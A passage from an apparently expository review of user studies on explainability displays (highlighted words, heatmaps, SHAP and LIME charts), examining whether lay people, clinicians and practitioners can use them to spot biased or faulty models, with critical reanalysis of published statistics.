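- Sentence length. The same red seemed less important in a longer sentence. With random scores between 0 and 1, the highest score averages 0.67 in a sentence of two words and 0.91 in a sentence of ten, so a long sentence usually contains something redder for comparison.
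- Rank. A word also seemed less important if other words in its sentence had higher scores. One participant gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it looked like the third darkest of four shades.
- Position in the session. Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences and showed no sign of levelling off.
- Sentiment. People gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because they would have relied on those words themselves.

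The effect of rank limits what a shared colour scale can achieve, because people still partly judge each word against its neighbours.

The effect of sentiment could be more harmful in an audit. Highlights are supposed to reveal when a faulty model relies on something that no sensible reader would use, such as punctuation. One participant couldn't see why a full stop highlighted in red would matter and gave it a 3. Some participants also treated very pale highlights as no highlight, although even a pale highlight represents a score above zero.

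### Which effects came back

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran a third study with English reviews, using Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports two more experiments with sentences from Wikipedia and another supposed fact-checker. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on people's ratings.

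| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank in sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
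| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |

Only word length had an effect in all five experiments. Position in the session had an effect in four, though in German the ratings levelled off about halfway through. The evidence that sentiment had an effect is weaker than the participants' comments suggest, because it comes from one experiment, and the *p*-value in the Integrated Gradients study was 0.06.

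Jacovi and colleagues report that capital letters had an effect with both random and SHAP scores, but their table gives a *p*-value of 0.71 for SHAP. In German, which capitalizes every noun, a capital first letter added 0.41 to the hidden total. The cut points in that experiment were about 1.7 apart on average, so 0.41 is about a quarter of a rating point. A word entirely in capitals gained about one point, with a wide margin of error.

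### The pull of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly asked whether the highlight on one word changes how people read the next. They distinguished pairs of words that form a phrase, such as "New York" or "ice hockey", from pairs that are merely adjacent. They counted two words as a phrase only if the words belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia.

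With random scores, a word tended to get a higher importance rating if the word to its left was in the same phrase and had a stronger highlight. For example, a deep red "New" would make a moderately red "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. An unrelated neighbour with a stronger highlight, on either side, made a word look less important, an effect called contrast. A neighbour to the right in the same phrase had no measurable effect.

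With SHAP scores, none of these three effects was significant, but the neighbouring word to the right in the same phrase now affected ratings. It shifted them towards its own score when the rated word's score was low, and away from it when the rated word's score was moderate. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on one another, whereas random scores do not. The second experiment was also smaller, and two of the three effects in the first were only just significant, with *p*-values of 0.038 and 0.049.

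Neighbouring words therefore seem to affect how people judge a highlighted word, but the results are too inconsistent to predict which way an auditor would err on a particular phrase. Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep scoring text word by word. Giving all of "New York" one colour would stop each word from affecting how readers judge the other, but the designer would need a rule for combining the two scores.

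### Bars and corrected colours

The third study by Schuff and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. Its 60 new participants each rated 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected colours.

The bar chart gave each word a vertical bar in a separate strip. The bars were all the same width, so a word's length did not affect how much colour it got. The top and bottom of the strip marked scores of 1 and 0.

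The colour correction used the statistical model from the first experiment in reverse. For each word, it predicted how important the word would seem in its actual sentence and how important the same score would seem in a fixed reference context:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *s* is the score, *x* describes the word and its sentence, and *u* is the predicted impression. The program made a word paler if *b* was positive, since the word would seem too important, and redder if *b* was negative. The program went through the sentence many times because changing one word's color also changes the ranks of the others.

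| Factor | Ordinary highlights | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes |
| Position in session | no | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
| Rank in sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Word position in sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | no | yes |
| Sentiment | no | no | yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length, the only effect that appeared in all five experiments. They did not remove the effect of rank, as Schuff and colleagues had expected, so people still compared each word with the others even when the display marked 0 and 1. Ratings with bars also drifted during the session.

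The colour correction did worse. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the effect of position in the session, but position had no significant effect with ordinary highlights in the same study (*p* = 0.26), so there may have been no effect to remove. Word length still had an effect, though a different one, and three other factors had a significant effect only with the corrected colours. One reason may be the reference context, which the program had picked from random combinations of characteristics. It describes a word of about 25 characters in a sentence of about four words, but the researchers had fitted the model only to words of fewer than 20 characters.

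Bars are therefore the better remedy, but people may not like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research abstracts each with help from a language model. The display showed the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, as background shading, darker or lighter text, or horizontal bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the shading 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the bars 1.75. They also found the bars more frustrating.

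These are opinions from five people, and the comparison did not test whether any display helped them read the scores more accurately. In the artery experiment, doctors preferred the rainbow colours, but students later missed the most when using them. Even the shaded background received low marks, while the model's stated probability averaged more than 4 out of 5. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, also disliked highlighted words. They suggested fewer highlights, with notes on why each word mattered.

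### Charts of a biased loan model

Charts for tabular data vary much more than highlighted text. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) classified 26 such charts by 27 yes-or-no properties, such as whether colour shows the direction of an effect and whether the chart prints exact values. They tested the charts with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

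Participants judged a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to approve loans. It consisted of decision trees rather than a neural network, but the same kinds of chart can be used for both. The model was heavily biased, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data. Each participant saw seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but received different recommendations.

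The first part of the study compared six displays from five tools, showing each display to a separate group of participants. SHAP's waterfall chart stacks arrows that lead from a starting value to the final probability, while its force plot packs them into a single bar. LIME draws bars to the left and right, and ELI5 prints a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles use a small graph for each feature (here, a column in the data, such as age) to show how the model's output would change if only that feature changed. Anchors gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same recommendation. The researchers used the same order of importance and the same contribution values for all the displays so that they would be comparing only the designs.

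| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model least with the last two displays, which do not state how much each feature contributed. With these displays, they also saw the least bias in the model and trusted it the most. The comparison of understanding is somewhat unfair, because the questions were about which feature had the most influence and which features pushed towards a yes or a no. Four of the displays show this directly, whereas the profiles have a different purpose, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge.

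Across all six groups, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain the link. In a statistical model of the three scores, each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The product is a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of understanding. With perceived bias accounted for, understanding had no significant effect of its own on trust.

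The model in this case treated men and women very differently, so people who understood it better had good reason to trust it less. Those who trusted it more after looking at the profile graphs had missed the problem, but a study that counted higher trust as a success would have ranked those graphs first. Better understanding shouldn't reduce trust in every model. To test whether trust rises and falls with a model's quality, researchers need to show people a sound model as well as a faulty one.

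The second part of the study did this in one of three controlled experiments. The effect sizes are again Cohen's *d*.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add exact values to the profile graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a display designed to obscure bias | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, showing exact values when participants hovered over a graph made the model much easier to understand and its bias slightly easier to notice. The effect on noticing bias (*d* = 0.22) means that a randomly chosen person with exact values would report more bias than a randomly chosen person without them about 56% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve.

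The second experiment used one display that combined the clearest elements of the others. With this display, people trusted the fairer model more, even though it was slightly less accurate (79% against 81%).

In the third experiment, two groups saw the same biased model. One group's combined display was as simple as possible, without axes. The other group's display showed profile graphs when participants moved the mouse over a feature. The group with the busier display saw less bias and trusted the model more, although both groups understood it almost equally well. A developer could make a biased model seem more acceptable by adding accurate information to the display.

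The published statistics make the small effects look more certain than they are. Kaufman and colleagues report *p*-values below 0.001 for them, but with about 75 people per group, a *d* of 0.22 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.18. The published values would fit an analysis that treated each person's seven answers as coming from seven people. If that is what happened, averaging each person's answers first would probably increase the effect sizes somewhat, so the correct *p*-values may be lower than 0.18. The gain in understanding from exact values and the extra trust in the fairer model are large enough to remain statistically significant after this correction. The effects of display on perceived bias and trust are plausible but would need a larger experiment to confirm.

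Everyone in the first and third experiments saw the biased model, so a higher score for perceived bias always counted as an improvement. If exact values also make people suspicious of fair models, they would raise the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate. This is plausible, since some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

Participants' own interests were associated with a much larger difference in trust than any of the displays. Participants trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or to refuse them one for good reason. The effect size for these two cases together was 1.26.

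### Explanations made from random numbers

A more extreme test of persuasion is to give people an explanation that contains no information about the model. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did this with classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not. They recruited 327 people and analysed the answers of 286. Each participant used one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and saw either no highlights or four highlighted words per tweet. The highlights marked either the words that had decided the classification or words picked at random.

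Random highlights did not make people trust a classifier more. They lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, while faithful highlights left it unchanged. Both kinds lowered trust in the classifier that was 97% accurate. Faithful highlights also did not increase trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong. But participants could check each label by reading the tweet. An auditor who can't easily check the model's answers may depend more on the explanation.

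In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) used random explanations in a harder task. They asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. The cases came from real data, but the researchers had altered them so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The chart had a red line for the overall bias and a bar for each feature's contribution. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts came from a random number generator, so neither could help participants judge a case.

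Daish and colleagues measured fairness by how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups of candidates, regardless of which group did better. They conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but most of the apparent improvement could come from the number of decisions. Someone who decides eight cases alone sees four men and four women, so one mistake changes the accuracy for one sex by 25 percentage points. With 32 cases, one mistake changes it by about 6 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that many common measures of gaps between groups are too large on average, especially when the groups are small.

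The last row of the table gives the average gap for someone who treats both groups exactly alike and is right 60% of the time.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI advice (16) | With advice and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

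None of the measured gaps is larger than the gap expected by chance, and the two shrink at almost the same rate. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but from these figures it seems that they did. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

They also report that participants became better at denying parole to the right people. The average share of denied candidates who had in fact reoffended rose from 45% to 53% with AI advice and to 63% with the charts. The 45% figure is surprisingly low. Half of all candidates had reoffended, so with 60% accuracy, more than half of the people denied parole should have been reoffenders. Perhaps the analysis gave a score of zero to participants who denied parole to nobody, which is much more likely in 8 decisions than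 in 32.

The other results show little sign of persuasion. Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the charts and 57% with them, not a significant difference, and their confidence hardly changed. The main clear effect was that they found the system harder to use with the charts, scoring its usability at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without them.

If the charts had made decisions fairer, the result would have been mixed for audits, because it would mean that a professional-looking chart can change people's decisions without containing any facts about the model. A chart showing invented low bias might then reassure an auditor as easily as one showing invented high bias might alert them. As it is, the clearest evidence that a display can raise trust without good reason comes from the loan experiment, where all the information was accurate.

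### From lay readers to auditors

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople. The effect of word length is the most likely to carry over to auditors, because it appeared in every experiment and probably depends on how much colour people see. Experience may reduce the drift during a session, since German ratings levelled off after about 75 sentences and auditors may see thousands.

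Effects that depend on people's knowledge are harder to transfer. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people how a classifier had labelled handwritten digits and used similar examples to explain the labels. When the digits were in Kannada, an unfamiliar script, people differed in how long they took, how correct they thought the classifier was and how helpful they found the examples. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), laypeople used explanations to learn about the model's output, while experts compared them with what they already knew.

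An auditor who knows the subject may therefore notice an odd highlight that a layperson would accept. But experts also have firmer ideas about what ought to matter, so they could be more prone to the mistake of the participant who marked down the red full stop.

Technical training doesn't guarantee better judgment. The lay participants in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) did not trust a model significantly more when they could see how it worked, but an earlier study that the paper cites found that data scientists tended to trust interpretability tools too much. Charts could therefore mislead professionals more than the small average effects in lay samples suggest.

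## Experiments on whether people detect faulty models

Most of the experiments described so far compared one display with another. To test whether a heatmap helps an auditor at all, researchers also need a control group that sees only the images and the model's answers. Many studies include such a group, and their results depend heavily on the task.

### Benefits, null results and costs

Müller found this comparison in 47 of the 68 studies she reviewed. Saliency maps improved performance in 26 of them, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. The counts total more than 47 because the maps can help in one condition of a study and hurt in another. The counts measure how common each outcome is, but not how large the effects are. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

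When people had to classify the images themselves, maps rarely helped, whether the images showed everyday objects or bird species that look alike. Studies that found a benefit had usually compared the maps with random guessing. Maps did help in teaching, where people who saw them as feedback while learning to tell similar species apart did better in a later test.

Maps were more useful when people had to judge the model, especially when they had to find a bug or a bias. In these tasks, maps helped mainly when the model's prediction was wrong, whereas in image tasks they helped only when it was right. Müller attributes this to maps showing only location. The snow behind a wolf is separate from the wolf, so a map can reveal that a network relies on the snow. But if a network confuses two species of fox, the evidence for both may lie on the same part of the animal, making the two maps look alike.

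This seems encouraging for auditors, who look for bugs and biases, but two of the papers that Müller counts as evidence of a benefit drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

### A dog classifier with planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

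One model was sound, another had random numbers in its last layer, and a third was trained on randomly assigned labels. In a fourth condition, the sound model had to classify breeds that were not in its training data. The remaining model relied on the wrong evidence because the researchers had given each breed its own background in the training photographs, so that beagles always stood in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. The test photographs had these backgrounds too.

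People rejected the model with the random layer, the model with random labels and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. They rarely cited the heatmap as a reason. The model that relied on backgrounds is the more important test for an audit, because such a model can classify every breed correctly. The table shows the average ratings.

| Attribution method | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds | Difference |
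|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People clearly preferred the sound model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty model slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. This is likely because the dog's outline stayed visible in those maps, as the junco's outline did in the 2018 randomization tests.

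Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps, since some participants still recommended the faulty model and the ratings varied widely. The averages support a milder conclusion, at least for two of the three methods. But Müller goes too far when she cites this experiment as showing that people were less likely to recommend a biased model when they saw heatmaps, because every participant saw them.

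The study had no control group, so the low ratings might also reflect the odd photographs, which showed dogs in front of waterfalls and on sand dunes. However, people gave the same model a middling rating when shown the same kind of photographs with Integrated Gradients maps, which makes this explanation less likely.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing control group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They also varied whether people knew about the possible fault, by telling only one of two groups that the dog classifier might rely on irrelevant signals. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before.

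Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and some saw only the predictions. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as "striped pattern". A fourth display showed the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Display | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
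|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues point out that when people weren't warned, no display led them to reject the faulty model, and when they were, only TCAV did. But people who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whether or not they were warned. People who saw only the predictions couldn't tell the two models apart, and those who were warned even preferred the faulty one.

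The heatmaps were useful if a rating of 3 leads an auditor to examine the model more closely, but not if the model goes on sale anyway. The evidence for the benefit is fairly weak, because medians on a five-point scale usually move in whole steps, and in the group with a warning, heatmaps had no statistically significant effect on the rating of the faulty model. The warning did not change the median ratings given by people with heatmaps.

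The same paper tested the maps without participants, and the results suggest why a warning may not be enough. The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds. They added one of three signals to images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the signal, they then added it to images of other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class with the signal, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

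They then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the signal, using the similarity index SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps. The table gives the results for images with the tag.

| Attribution method | Hands: faulty network | Hands: sound network | Dogs: faulty network | Dogs: sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
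| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, the maps marked the tag more strongly when the network used it. On the dog photographs, the maps hardly differed, and the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more strongly when the network did not use it. An auditor who suspects that a network uses the tag and sees it highlighted could therefore raise a false alarm. Sharp edges had caused the same problem in the randomization tests.

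The blurred background caused the opposite problem. The maps largely failed to show it even when the network relied on it, and their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. Even a map that highlighted the background would be hard to interpret, because the colour wouldn't show that the network was relying on the blur.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may never look at an image that contains one. The only clue would then be something unusual in the maps of ordinary images. On the X-rays without tags, the maps of faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't reveal the tag, because these images don't contain it.

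*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals of this kind. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. Such a score can show that the explanations contain the information, but not that an auditor would notice it.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

Researchers can also test whether people understand a model by having them predict what it will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's answers, then predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants also saw a map from layer-wise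 relevance propagation beside every example.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (*p* = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph per person. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (71%).

The published figures allow a closer look at where the gain came from. The paper gives accuracy for each type of photograph, once for everyone and once apparently for the group with maps. If both groups had 32 people, the remaining numbers follow:

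| Network's answer | Photographs | Right with maps | Right without maps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | 6 | 80% (calculated) | 79% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 44% | 30% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 49% | 45% |

The calculated values reproduce the published total of 55.1% for the group without maps, so they are probably about right. By these values, nearly all of the gain came from cases where the network was wrong. The hit rate, here the share of the network's mistakes that people predicted, rose from about 37% to 47%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 20%. An auditor would want this from a heatmap, and it agrees with Müller's finding that maps help most when the model is wrong. But Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about types of error, because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs and included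 none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

Participants also named the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Parts of the animal that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 84% of the answers from people with maps and 55% of the answers from people without them. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Maps changed what people thought mattered, and could lead an auditor to overlook causes that aren't confined to one part of the image, such as poor lighting.

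Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments of this type, which Müller describes in her review. Heatmaps helped people predict the answers of a biased network and of one that distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not of one that often confused two species of fox. The results differed even though participants had the same task each time, so a single experiment like these is weak evidence about heatmaps in general.

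Colin and colleagues also tried maps computed from the image alone, without using the network. People did worse with these than with no map, so the real maps helped because of their content and not just because they gave people something to look at.

Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to guess which wrong label a network had given an image, and heatmaps made their guesses worse. This happened when the network had confused things that look alike or had relied on the background. The heatmaps made no difference when the network had labelled another object in the image, or when the original label was wrong.

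The result for backgrounds seems to contradict the other experiments, in which maps exposed such errors, but these participants had a harder task. A map that highlights water around a bird may show that something is wrong without showing which of many water birds the network predicted.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the network's label, its confidence and typical examples of the class. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heatmaps computed from the network, one group's by Grad-CAM and the other's by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the network's answer. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph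 and does not use the network. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network.

| Display | Everyday images: correct | Dog breeds: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
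| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no better than a heatmap unrelated to the network, and neither improved on the confidence score alone. For dog breeds, which laypeople know less well, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate. Two thirds of the labels in the full set of images were wrong, half of them because the researchers had tampered with the photograph. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was with the dogs.

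The results change when they include only untampered photographs and weight each type by how common it is in practice. For everyday images, people with only the confidence score were then right 84.8% of the time, and the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8%. Most labels are right in practice, so accepting them tends to raise people's scores on this measure. Heatmaps could therefore have raised the score by making people more willing to accept labels, without helping them detect errors. Leaving out the tampered photographs may also explain part of the change.

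Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 AI experts as well, who also did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM.

*HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2021), with nearly 1,000 participants, found that explanations led people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. People couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones using Grad-CAM or any of three networks with built-in explanations. According to Müller, participants in one task chose among four possible answers, each with its own map and a neutral name such as "class 1". They did better than random guessing, but that is a very easy standard to meet because they had only the maps to go on.

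These experiments ask people to check one answer at a time, which is closer to using a model's advice than to auditing the model. An auditor who rejected a correct answer of "wolf" because the heatmap highlighted the snow would be marked wrong.

### Ability, satisfaction and mathematical scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three criteria for choosing among heatmaps in a study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw heatmaps from one attribution method. For each of 12 classes, they looked at three images with heatmaps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six further images it would get right. The researchers also rated the heatmaps with seven mathematical metrics.

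| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the network (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Images misjudged | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, by only two to three points. Their satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between displays, so asking them which display worked would not have revealed this difference. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization tests, scored better on the mathematical metrics.

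Kares and colleagues also examined whether any metric predicted how well people did. Overlap, the share of a map's scores inside the box around the object, seemed the most promising. When it rose by 0.1, estimates were about 1.4 points more accurate with Grad-CAM and 1.8 with Guided Backpropagation. For several other metrics, better scores went with worse estimates. But the scores varied only across 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced any of these results. Nguyen and colleagues used many more images and found that overlap predicted people's accuracy poorly.

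The study had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped.

### How good is the case for heatmaps?

Defenders of heatmaps can argue that many of the null results come from unsuitable tasks. For example, one study in Müller's review asked people to guess the age of faces. The hard part of that task is turning wrinkles into a number of years, and a map of which parts of the image influenced the network doesn't help with that. Results are better when the fault has a location in the image. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, people trusted the faulty classifier less after seeing the explanations.

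The alternatives are also weak, since predictions and accuracy figures can't reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason if the test images contain the same misleading signal as the training images. In the 2022 experiment, people who had only predictions didn't notice the fault. Even a modest shift in judgment is useful if the auditor would otherwise have no warning.

The first argument against heatmaps is that the successful experiments may have been easier than a real audit. Researchers usually planted a single visible fault and showed it in a small set of images, while a real auditor may have to find an unknown fault in thousands of images. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no control group, and they asked the same people about trust twice, which may itself have suggested that something was wrong.

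The benefit also depends on the attribution method. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues (2023) that Müller reviews, people had to say whether a network relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance, much as in the experiment with the dog backgrounds. Maps were also better at showing that a network relied on the artefact than at showing that it didn't, although an auditor needs to be able to show both.

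Finally, of the 25 studies that compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, 19 found the plain maps inferior. Many of the researchers were presenting their own method and had reason to choose a task that suited it. Still, every study that combined maps with information about what the network had recognised in the highlighted area found the combination more helpful.

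On balance, heatmaps can help people suspect a visible, localized fault, but a heatmap that shows no fault is poor evidence that a model is sound. Researchers can test a suspected fault directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag to other images and counted how many predictions changed.

### Where overconfidence might come from

Heatmaps could also do harm by making auditors more confident without making them more accurate. Alqaraawi and colleagues compared groups with and without heatmaps, and found that accuracy was higher with heatmaps but confidence was about the same. Participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues were far too confident, but they all saw heatmaps, and they might have been just as overconfident without them. In the 2026 parole experiment, charts of random numbers hardly changed people's confidence.

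The evidence that heatmaps encourage people to agree with a model is stronger than the evidence that they raise confidence. Müller cites several studies in which heatmaps increased agreement but not accuracy. In one, people shown heatmaps agreed more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

One proposed explanation is that people take a highlight on the right object as proof that the model reasoned correctly. Müller reports that people tend to assume an answer is correct when a map highlights informative areas. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the explanation directly, by varying whether maps marked sensible areas. Well-placed maps led people to agree with predictions whether or not they were correct. The study isolates the effect of the highlight's position on agreement, but it doesn't show what people believed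 about the model's reasoning. In the study of faces, however, distorted maps made no difference.

A second explanation is that auditors stop searching once they find an example that confirms their suspicion. The evidence comes from interviews by Balayn and colleagues (2022) with AI developers, some of whom settled on a problem after seeing only a few images and did not look for others. Interviews cannot establish that heatmaps cause this, because developers may do the same with a list of wrong predictions. An experiment could plant two faults in a model and test whether heatmaps make people who find the first less likely to find the second.

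People may also mistake a display that is easy to read for an understanding of the model. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found that people repeated more of a model's errors when the maps were easier to use, and Müller considers it possible that such maps are more seductive. Kares and colleagues observed something similar. After an introduction and two practice rounds, 96% of their participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but they then misjudged well over a third of the images.

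Neither study isolated the effect of ease of reading. The maps in Biessmann and Refiano's study came from different attribution methods, so they also differed in content. The participants in the study by Kares and colleagues may have understood the instructions but lacked the information to do the task. A better test would be to draw the same scores in an easy-to-read style and a hard-to-read one, then measure both confidence and accuracy.

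## Studies of clinicians and machine-learning practitioners

Clinicians know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis, and data scientists know how models go wrong, so either group might recognize that a display is misleading when laypeople would not. The studies of clinicians test this only indirectly, because participants had to diagnose a patient rather than judge the model. The tasks in the studies of practitioners were closer to auditing a model, but the largest of these studies used charts of tabular data instead of heatmaps.

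### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and three with ratings from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray.

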